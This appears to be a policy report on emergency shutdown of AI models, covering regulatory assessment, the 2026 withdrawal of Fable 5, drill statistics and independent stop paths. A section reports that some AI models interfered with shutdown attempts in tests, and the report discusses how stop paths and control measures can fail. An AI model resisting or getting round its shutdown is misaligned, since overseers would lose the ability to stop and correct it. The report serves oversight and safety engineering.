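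Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers assess most stop buttons themselves. Providers of high-risk systems for hiring, education, policing, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses follow a procedure called internal control. They check their own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, without an outside body.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may use internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications, and must otherwise go to a notified body. If the high-risk rules applied today, these providers would need outside assessment because the standards are unfinished. AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body.

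The systems that get an outside check are not necessarily the hardest to stop safely. An outside body might check the stop function of a face recognition system at an office entrance, even though that system can usually stop without much danger if a guard can open the door. Water supply software is harder to stop safely, but its provider would decide alone whether a halt was safe.

The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself and appoint independent experts to help. But the EU AI Act doesn't require these models to have a stop button, so the experts would have no stopping requirement to test against.

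### Assessors that already have access

Some outside evaluators already examine frontier AI developers using internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

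OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access of this kind would be valuable for checking a shutdown, because only someone inside the company can see whether researchers are still running a model that has stopped answering customers. Shutdown does not appear to be in the publicly described remit of any of these assessors, who have so far worked on other questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), for example, estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have published the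 results of a shutdown drill.

More auditors are due by the end of the year. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord with six American companies, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the plan centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The companies agreed on dates in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

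- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these dated commitments mentions shutdown, although "technical safety controls" could include it. The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts in early January may have nothing to audit against for several weeks, because the minimum standards aren't due until the end of January.

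The standards will be internal, so each company may write its own. An auditor could confirm that a company meets its standard without learning whether the standard is adequate, just as a tester can check a press's stopping time against a limit its maker chose. A company that promises to stop a model within five minutes and one that promises to do so within a day could both pass.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

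One order has tested part of what shutting down an AI model would involve. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards.

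Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Fortune). Accounts of the next day differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously told it of a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

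In a directive to Anthropic, the US government used export controls for the first time to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and one other model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

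Anthropic cut off every customer, which was more than the order required. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A total stop was therefore easier than a partial one. Similarly, a company might pass a test of the account suspensions in the AI Kill Switch Act when given a list of account names, but fail if the order described people by a characteristic the company had never recorded.

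#### Four hours and 38 minutes

The most precise public evidence of the stopping time is a customer's log. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's blog post, includes the output of a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The last successful reply arrived at 9:57:59 pm Eastern time. The next attempt failed at 9:59:00 pm, with an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

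That was about four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive. A service answering 1,000 requests a second would answer about 17 million in that time.

The log covers one account and one way of reaching the model, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. It also doesn't separate the time executives and lawyers spent reading the order from the time engineers needed to carry it out, which may have been only minutes. The total time matters to someone facing a dangerous model, but a company trying to shorten it would need to know which part was slow.

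Willison did not need Anthropic's permission or any special access to run this check. A government could get a much better measurement by running the same script from hundreds of accounts in different countries, but it would still learn only whether the model answered customers.

#### What the withdrawal reached

Developers often sell their models through other companies as well as directly. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offered Fable 5 in its Copilot programming assistant. In an editor's note dated 12 June, GitHub (2026) reported that it had suspended the model everywhere in Copilot. The table shows the known extent of the withdrawal.

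| Place where a model could run | What happened | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Access ended on the evening of 12 June | Anthropic's statement and one customer's log |
| GitHub Copilot | Access ended on 12 June, at an unknown hour | GitHub's notice |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services | Access had ended by 30 June, at unknown times | Anthropic's promise to re-enable it |
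| Use by Anthropic's foreign employees | The order prohibited it | No outside confirmation |
| Use by Anthropic's American employees | Unknown | None |
| Mythos Preview, an earlier model | Some organisations kept access | Cisco and Dragos, two of those organisations |

Resellers make a shutdown harder to verify because each may keep its own records and run its own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends checking whether a provider could still route requests to a suspended model. It also suggests searching for alternative model names and automatic fallback rules, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. An inspector could use customers' records to check the developer's account of the shutdown.

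An inspector also needs a list of the models an order covers, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic had given this earlier system to roughly 200 organisations. The directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so leaving the preview running for some American users was compatible with its wording. But The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join the programme, could no longer have access, and that it was unclear how the company was deciding who could. A tester who checked only the two named models might pass the shutdown, while one who thought the order was about a dangerous capability might fail it because the preview was still running.

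#### Who confirmed the stop

Anthropic announced the withdrawal itself, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported it in Fortune. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The official's confirmation showed that the order was real, but not that Anthropic had carried it out. The government does not appear to have published any check of its own.

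The public evidence that customer access stopped is fairly good for Fable 5, because hundreds of millions of people could have noticed if it had kept answering. Access to Mythos 5 is harder to judge because few organisations had it. Internal use is harder still to judge because no customer could observe it.

#### How access returned

The government approved Mythos 5 on 26 June for a first group of American users, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that officials lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

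Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique found by Amazon in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards.

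This sequence is more like a machine's reset than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act, because the company fixed the reported fault, government researchers tested the safeguards, and the government then allowed a restart. But nobody had set the conditions for a restart in advance. If the classifier had blocked 95 percent of attempts, neither Anthropic nor an outside tester could have known whether that was enough.

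The two sides also never agreed that the fault justified the stop. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one with openly available weights, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It has since begun drafting a shared scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Severity would depend on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could help outsiders check the reason for an order, but it would cover misuse by people, not a model acting on its own.

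#### What the withdrawal left untested

Anthropic showed that a developer can withdraw a very widely used model from customers in one evening. The conditions were favourable because the company had decided to comply, its staff could presumably use their normal tools, and neither model was trying to prevent the withdrawal. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so the disruption was smaller than if every Claude model had stopped. However, British hospitals were among the users who lost access, according to a member of the UK Parliament whom Nolan cites.

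A developer can also end public access to a model while still running inference on it. Anthropic and CAISI tested the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, which probably meant running the model while the public could not use it. Those tests might have violated an order to stop inference. The models' return also shows that Anthropic had kept the weights, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

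Nobody had to stop a training run, find a copy a researcher had forgotten, or halt an agent that had moved to someone else's servers. A company that successfully withdrew a model from customers could still fail at any of these.

An outsider would have had trouble telling from the data centres' electricity use whether inference had stopped. Other Claude models kept running, and many customers presumably moved to them, so the same chips may have stayed busy. Electricity use would be better evidence if every model in a building had to stop. To check that one model among several has stopped, an inspector needs records of which model each chip is running, and some assurance that the company has not altered those records.

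### How many drills would be enough?

The June withdrawal was a single success, which is very weak statistical evidence of reliability. The method that gives 2,995 successful tests for a rocket's flight safety system also gives the highest failure rate, *p*, still compatible with *n* successes in a row at 95 percent confidence:

Upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one successful test, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the shutdown's failure rate is 95 percent. After 30 tests with no failures, it is 9.5 percent. Engineers often approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of successes, which gives 10 percent here. A company could therefore pass a monthly drill for two and a half years and still have a shutdown that fails about one time in ten.

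| Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as | Time needed with monthly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | One month |
| 10 | 26 percent | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 2.5 years |
| 59 | 5 percent | 5 years |
| 299 | 1 percent | 25 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | 250 years |

To show 99.9 percent reliability, a developer would need about 3,000 consecutive successful drills, which would take more than eight years at one drill a day. If one drill in 30 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 15 percent. A developer with one failure would need about 4,740 drills to show 99.9 percent reliability.

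The calculation assumes that the drills are independent. If engineers run 30 drills in one afternoon with the same software and staff, they learn little more than they would from one or two, because a hidden fault that doesn't affect the first drill probably won't affect the rest. If they spread the drills over several years, an early success may have come from a version of the system that is no longer in use, because developers keep changing their models and the software that runs them.

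The drills must also resemble the emergency. Suppose a company has passed 30 drills, all of them using the same administrator account, and that one emergency in five would involve an intruder or a model disabling that account. If the shutdown always fails in those emergencies and fails up to 9.5 percent of the time in the others, the overall failure rate could be as high as:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095 = 0.276

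That is about 28 percent, nearly three times the limit that the drills seem to support. More drills with the same account would not reveal the problem, and even an infinite number would leave a failure rate of 20 percent.

An assessor could test an AI shutdown by causing faults on purpose, as in fault injection testing of machinery. The assessor could block the usual administrator account, disconnect the main control server, or start an unlisted copy of the model and see whether the company finds it. Blocking the account would show in one attempt whether the shutdown depends on it. Because each fault tests a specific way the shutdown might fail, a few well-chosen ones could be more useful than dozens of routine drills.

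Developers could also test parts of the system separately. For example, a company could move customers off a different small group of servers each day, then stop those servers with little disruption. Within a year it might have thousands of results on whether individual servers stop on command. But if one control system sends all the commands, those results would not show how often that system fails, or whether it can stop every server at once. As with rooftop solar, shared software can make thousands of devices fail together. The company would still need some full drills, perhaps at a quiet hour and with an older model ready to take over.

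Any drill needs a pass mark before it starts. An assessor might require that all inference by a named model stop within five minutes of an unannounced order, including internal use and copies at resellers, and that nothing restart without approval. If the company sets the pass mark afterwards, it could choose one that fits the results, so even 30 successes may not show that the model can be shut down as required.

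## Which assumptions behind emergency stops hold for AI models

Drills can measure how well a shutdown works, but not whether an AI model is the kind of thing that an emergency stop makes safe. Someone who assumes it is might reason that machines have tested emergency stops, so AI models can have them too. That argument depends on five premises:

1. There is one bounded thing to stop.
2. Stopping it ends the hazard.
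3. People who depend on it are safe while it is off.
4. Someone can test the stop at a bearable cost.
5. The thing does not act on its own stop device.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detecting a problem among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Machines don't always satisfy the five premises either. For example, a production line has no obvious boundary, and a humanoid robot may fall on someone when its power goes off. Engineers have dealt with many such cases by changing the design or the requirement, and some of those remedies would also work for AI.

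### Is there one bounded thing to stop?

Unlike a factory press, which an inspector can walk around, a hosted AI model may run on thousands of servers, some owned by other companies. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon offered it from Virginia and Stockholm through one service, and in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region through another, according to Channy (2026), a post on Amazon's cloud blog. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew the model three days later by asking Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status page, puts the notice about four hours after the government's order but doesn't show when access ended.

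Some copies of a model are beyond its developer's control. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no kill switch for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them and could not see what they were doing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At an earlier hearing in a parallel California case, the government's lawyer did not dispute that the company couldn't alter or cut off those copies, S&P Global reported, although the government said an audit was under way. A stop requirement that applied only to Anthropic would therefore not stop these copies.

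But the boundary doesn't have to be physical. ISO already lets designers divide linked machinery into spans of control if each is clearly defined. For a hosted model, the span could be every copy that the developer or its resellers run, including copies for internal use. Anyone else who runs the model, such as the Pentagon, would need their own stop.

How much of that span the stop must reach depends on the hazard. Suppose a model runs on 20,000 servers and a stop command reaches 99.9 percent of them, leaving 20 running. If the problem is customers misusing the model, they have lost nearly all of their access. If the problem is one agent acting out of control, that agent could still be running on one of the 20. A grid operator can accept a few solar panels that don't respond, but someone trying to stop a particular agent needs to reach the server it runs on.

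An agent may also have started other programs, such as a script on a rented server that sends emails every hour. The script is ordinary software, so it keeps running after the model stops. Developers can limit this problem by recording every program an agent starts and giving those programs accounts that expire with the agent's task. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, recommends limiting an AI system's resources and permissions to those its task strictly requires. Having fewer permissions also reduces what an agent can leave behind.

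#### Openly released weights

The premise fails for models whose developers have published the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't remotely stop the model on their computers and may not know who has a copy. Removing the original download page prevents some new copies but doesn't affect existing ones, and anyone who has the weights can share them again.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether a system that has spread widely across personal computers can technically be stopped. Cloud companies could stop many copies of the most capable open models, which generally need expensive servers, but smaller models can run on equipment at home. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response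 for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, adds that open models are harder to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

Developers could try to keep some control by building models that run only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues place this idea in their lowest category of technological readiness, for measures that lack working prototypes. They see no technological obstacle to restricting the release of weights, although this would deprive researchers and small companies of models they can run and study themselves.

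An emergency stop requirement is therefore unsuitable for published weights. The AI Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives mostly avoids the problem by covering companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside it, though when updating the act's definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies make weights available. Any safety check on an open model must happen before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish.

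### Does stopping it end the hazard?

When a conveyor stops, it no longer pulls on a trapped arm, but an AI agent's actions can continue to cause harm after the agent has stopped, because a deleted file stays deleted and a bank may already have paid out the money. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports a warning from China's national computer emergency team that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could misunderstand its user and completely delete emails and important production data.

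Neither an emergency stop on a machine nor the shutdown of an AI agent undoes harm already done. Each prevents further harm, and how much it prevents depends on how fast it works. If a faulty agent makes two wrong payments a second, it makes 600 in five minutes and 28,800 in four hours. The payments continue until someone notices the fault and stops the agent, so slow detection can do as much harm as a slow shutdown. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An engineer looking at unusual server logs might need such a threshold, unlike a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a belt.

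Delaying irreversible actions gives the stop time to work. Suppose an AI agent makes payments through a bank, and staff need 15 minutes to notice a fault, five to decide what to do and five to stop the agent. If the bank holds each payment for at least 25 minutes, staff can cancel all the wrong ones. Engineers use similar reasoning to set a light curtain's distance from a machine.

A delayed stop doesn't help when the model's answer is the hazard. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a model explaining how to design a new pathogen. The damage may already be done once the user has the text, so the proposal calls for a filter that blocks such answers automatically. The filter serves the same purpose as a machine guard, and developers shouldn't replace it with an emergency stop.

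ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An AI developer would be wrong to claim a similar exemption for a model that gives dangerous answers. Stopping the model cannot undo an answer that someone has already received, but it prevents the model from giving the same answer to the next user who asks.

A stopped model can also become dangerous again when it restarts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containment, which halts an incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes its cause. If several AI agents have set off a chain reaction in a market, disconnecting them may end it, and engineers can then repair whatever linked them. But if a system is working against human control, lifting containment too early could allow the incident to resume. The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident and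 confirm that it is real, so a government would need to develop those parts separately.

### Are people who depend on the model safe while it is off?

An operator who stops a saw usually loses some working time. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to sort test results by urgency, and the model stops at night with 400 results waiting. A doctor spending two minutes on each would need more than 13 hours to review them all, and an urgent result could be among the last.

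Replacing a model can take much longer than stopping it. When the Pentagon was considering excluding Anthropic, the security industry association ASIS International reported that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change how they supplied data and check that the replacement models worked as the military expected.

Developers have withdrawn AI systems quickly, but mostly before many people relied on them. *Deployment Corrections* notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. A developer might be slower to withdraw a model that hospitals and power companies had used for a year.

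#### Partial stops and fallbacks

A developer can restrict a model without turning it off. *Deployment Corrections* lists measures such as limiting the number of requests, disabling a feature, blocking certain users and prohibiting high-stakes uses. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people but kept the rest of the service running, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

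A partial stop works only if the developer knows which part is dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical company that discovers attackers can get past its model's safeguards. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but withdraws it completely because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Attackers could also break into the accounts of hospitals exempted from a stop, so hospitals need a fallback instead.

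The fallback could be an earlier model, conventional software or people. An earlier model is convenient, but it may have the same fault, particularly if the developer trained both on similar data. Conventional software is more predictable but may do less. People can take over only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work. Gruetzemacher warns that people may lose those skills as they come to depend on AI.

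ISO wants workers to be able to press an emergency stop without first weighing the consequences, and a working fallback would bring AI closer to meeting that goal. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that governments are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. The hospital could test whether it is ready by working without the model one night every few months, with extra doctors on call.

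For some uses, no fallback would be good enough. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that developers and governments should reject certain deployments, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever their benefits. *Deployment Corrections* accepts that it can be safer to limit a model's role from the start than to plan for its sudden removal.

### Can someone test the stop at a bearable cost?

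For an ordinary hosted service, the cost of a drill seems bearable. A ten-minute drill would cost a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model at most about $190,000 in revenue, or about $9,500 for a company at the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million a year. The loss could be much smaller, because many customers pay by subscription or would try again later.

The interruption may matter more to customers. Ten minutes a week is about 0.1 percent of the time, which would use up the entire downtime allowance of a service guaranteed to be available 99.9 percent of the time. The developer could move customers to the fallback model during each drill, which would also test the fallback.

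Stopping a training run costs more per hour but doesn't waste the whole run, because developers regularly save the weights and can restart from the last saved version. If a run uses 50,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, every idle hour costs $125,000, plus the cost of repeating any work since the last save. One drill per run, timed just after a save, would be a small expense for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

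The assumption that an emergency stop can be tested in full fails for the most drastic measures. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes: measures that affect at most one data centre (Class 0), shutdowns of computing clusters or networks (Class 1), and widespread shutdowns of power and production (Class 2). A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so nobody could justify a full drill. Utilities cannot justify a full drill of automatic load shedding either, so they test only the relays.

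Governments could rehearse the decisions instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through a simulated incident, and Somani and colleagues also recommend training exercises. These would test whether people know whom to call and who can authorise a shutdown, but not whether the equipment works.

AI developers also have to repeat their tests more often than most machine makers, because they release new models and change the software that runs them several times a year. A type test of an emergency stop button stays useful for as long as the factory makes the same button. European machinery law requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a machine. A similar rule for AI could require a new drill after any change to the software that starts, stops or lists copies of the model.

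### Does the thing act on its own stop device?

A press doesn't interfere with its own stop button, though the button may be faulty. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats this risk as a form of loss of control, which it defines to include people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

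The calculations behind performance levels assume that parts fail at random. A contactor that fails once in a million hours is very unlikely to fail during the few seconds when someone needs it. But a model that interferes with its stop would do so during exactly those seconds, so the assumption would not hold. A long record of successful drills would offer little reassurance, because the model might have had no reason to interfere with any of them.

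Such tests don't show how common interference is in ordinary use, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a capable AI system won't necessarily seek power or resist intervention. But a developer doesn't need to know how likely interference is before protecting the stop from it. Machine builders likewise design the emergency stop to work even if the control program goes wrong, without estimating how often each possible fault will occur.

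### Keeping the stop path independent of the model

The stop path is everything between the person who decides to stop a model and the chips that run it, including accounts, networks, software and switches. A machine's emergency stop has to override its ordinary controls. The equivalent for an AI model is a stop path that works without the model's cooperation and that the model can't change.

A second emergency stop adds little protection if it shares a weakness with the first, as when two machine controllers use the same power supply. Suppose the ordinary shutdown command for an AI model fails in one emergency out of 100, and a separate way of cutting power to the servers fails in one out of 20. If the failures are independent, both stops fail in one emergency out of 2,000. But if both stops also depend on the same administrator account, and that account is lost in one emergency out of 200,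 they both fail in about one out of 180, which is 11 times as often as without the shared account.

For a hosted model, an independent emergency stop would at least have to use accounts and networks the model can't access. People would also have to write and review the stop software without relying on the model, which may be difficult for companies that use AI for most of their programming. Evidence that a stop worked should come from sources the model can't edit, such as power meters and logs on separate computers. When deciding whether to stop the model, staff also shouldn't rely on its own account of an incident.

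Some of the strongest protections are physical. Gruetzemacher suggests fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. He also draws on RAND research into security measures based on physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable AI could not get around. For example, even a very capable AI cannot run on a chip without electricity, though it could still be running on another chip elsewhere.

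Gruetzemacher also wants an AI system to go offline if its automatic circuit breaker stops working. One way to do this is with a permission that expires, like the one some Wi-Fi equipment needs to transmit. Each server would need to renew its permission to run the model every minute, and would stop if five renewals in a row failed. Staff would stop the model by ending the renewals, and even servers that had lost their connection would stop within about five minutes.

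If each renewal had a 1 percent chance of failing at random, a fleet of 10,000 servers would lose one server needlessly about every two years. If the renewal service itself failed, the whole fleet would stop in five minutes. The developer would therefore need a dependable renewal service and a fallback for customers. The method wouldn't stop a stolen copy of the model running on a server that doesn't check for permission.

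Every extra way to stop a model also gives attackers and careless employees another way to cause an outage. The people using a model may also not want its developer to be able to stop it. In the California case, the government's lawyer defended treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk by arguing that the company might use future updates to interfere with military operations. But the government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, according to S&P Global.

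A developer can reduce these risks by building a stop path that can only stop the model. An intruder could then cause an outage but couldn't read customers' data, change the model or restart it. If a customer runs the model on its own computers, as the Pentagon does, that customer could control the stop.

More people can be given the authority to stop a system than to restart it. *Deployment Corrections* points to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to halt the line. Zhang and colleagues note that companies providing computing power can also suspend the hardware an out-of-control model needs. This would be particularly useful if someone had locked the developer out of its own systems.

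### Six ways to stop an AI model

"Shutting down a model" can mean at least six different actions, each suited to a different hazard.

| Action | Hazard it addresses | What may continue | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One conversation or agent task goes wrong | Other sessions, and programs the agent has started | Yes, by starting a new session, though unsaved work may be lost |
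| Withdrawing access | Customers misuse the model | Use inside the company | Yes, by restoring access |
| Stopping inference | The model itself behaves dangerously, wherever it runs | Programs its agents have started | Yes, by loading the weights again |
| Halting training | A model is becoming dangerous, or acts dangerously during training | Finished versions of the model | Yes, from the last saved weights |
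| Cutting data centre power | Staff can no longer trust or use the software controls | Copies in other buildings | Mostly, but equipment may be damaged and data lost |
| Deleting weights | Someone could steal the model or run it again | Copies that other people hold | No, once every backup is gone |

Withdrawing access is the easiest action to reverse on a large scale, as the return of Fable 5 showed. But it does not stop a model that is causing trouble inside the company that built it.

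Stopping inference in an orderly way resembles a category 1 stop on a machine, because the system comes to rest before anyone removes the power. Cutting the power first is closer to a category 0 stop. It depends less on software, but it stops every other program in the building, possibly including the hospital's fallback. Staff would also have to disconnect the backup generators and batteries, or the servers would keep running.

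Deleting a model's weights is a poor way to stop it in an emergency. Deletion doesn't by itself end inference, because a running server holds its own copy of the weights in memory. It also destroys evidence that investigators may need, and nobody can easily prove that no backup remains. Deletion makes more sense later, once investigators have finished and the developer has decided never to use the model again.

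### An example requirement for one hosted model

The following requirement is an example for a single model that a developer runs as a hosted service and also sells through resellers. It answers the six questions that any emergency stop requirement should settle.

| Question | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Who or what may trigger it? | Two trained employees are on duty at all times. Either can start the stop alone, with a single action, through a stop path the model cannot access. |
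| What state must result? | No server is running inference or training on the model. Programs that its agents started have stopped, and the agents' accounts no longer work. The weights remain in locked storage. Hospitals and other critical customers are using a fallback within 60 seconds. |
| How soon? | 99 percent of servers stop within 60 seconds of the action, and all of them within five minutes. |
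| What does it reach? | Every copy run by the developer or its resellers, including internal copies. An inspector checks 500 randomly chosen servers that are not on the developer's list and finds none running the model. |
| How often may it fail? | No more than 5 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. The developer shows this with 59 successful weekly drills in a row, or 93 drills with one failure. Every three months, the stop must also work with the usual administrator account blocked. |
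| Who may restart? | An employee who did not order the stop and an outside assessor must both approve in writing. The fault must not recur in 299 trials. The model then handles 1 percent of its normal traffic for 24 hours before returning fully. |

Two inspectors should reach the same verdict on most of this, but the check for unlisted copies is weak. Even if none of the 500 servers checked is running the model, up to 0.6 percent of the unlisted servers could be, at 95 percent confidence, or about 600 in a company with 100,000 of them. An automatic check of every server would be better, provided it didn't depend on software the model could change.

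The restart rule draws on Gruetzemacher's suggestion to bring systems back in a "safe mode" until someone has verified that the threat is gone. *Deployment Corrections* similarly includes a ban on redeploying a model until it passes an independent review.

The drill and trial counts of 59, 93 and 299 follow from probability theory once someone has chosen the failure rates they are meant to rule out. Those rates, 5 percent for the stop and 1 percent for a recurring fault, have no empirical basis yet. Neither do the two people on duty, the 60-second and five-minute limits, the 99 percent target, the 500 servers, the weekly and three-monthly schedules, or the 1 percent of traffic for 24 hours. Anthropic took more than four hours to withdraw Fable 5, but that included the time it spent deciding how to respond.

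Developers could begin to replace these guesses by recording how long each part of a drill takes. Those records would show how quickly a stop can be carried out, but to set a safe limit, regulators would also need to know how quickly harm grows in real incidents.
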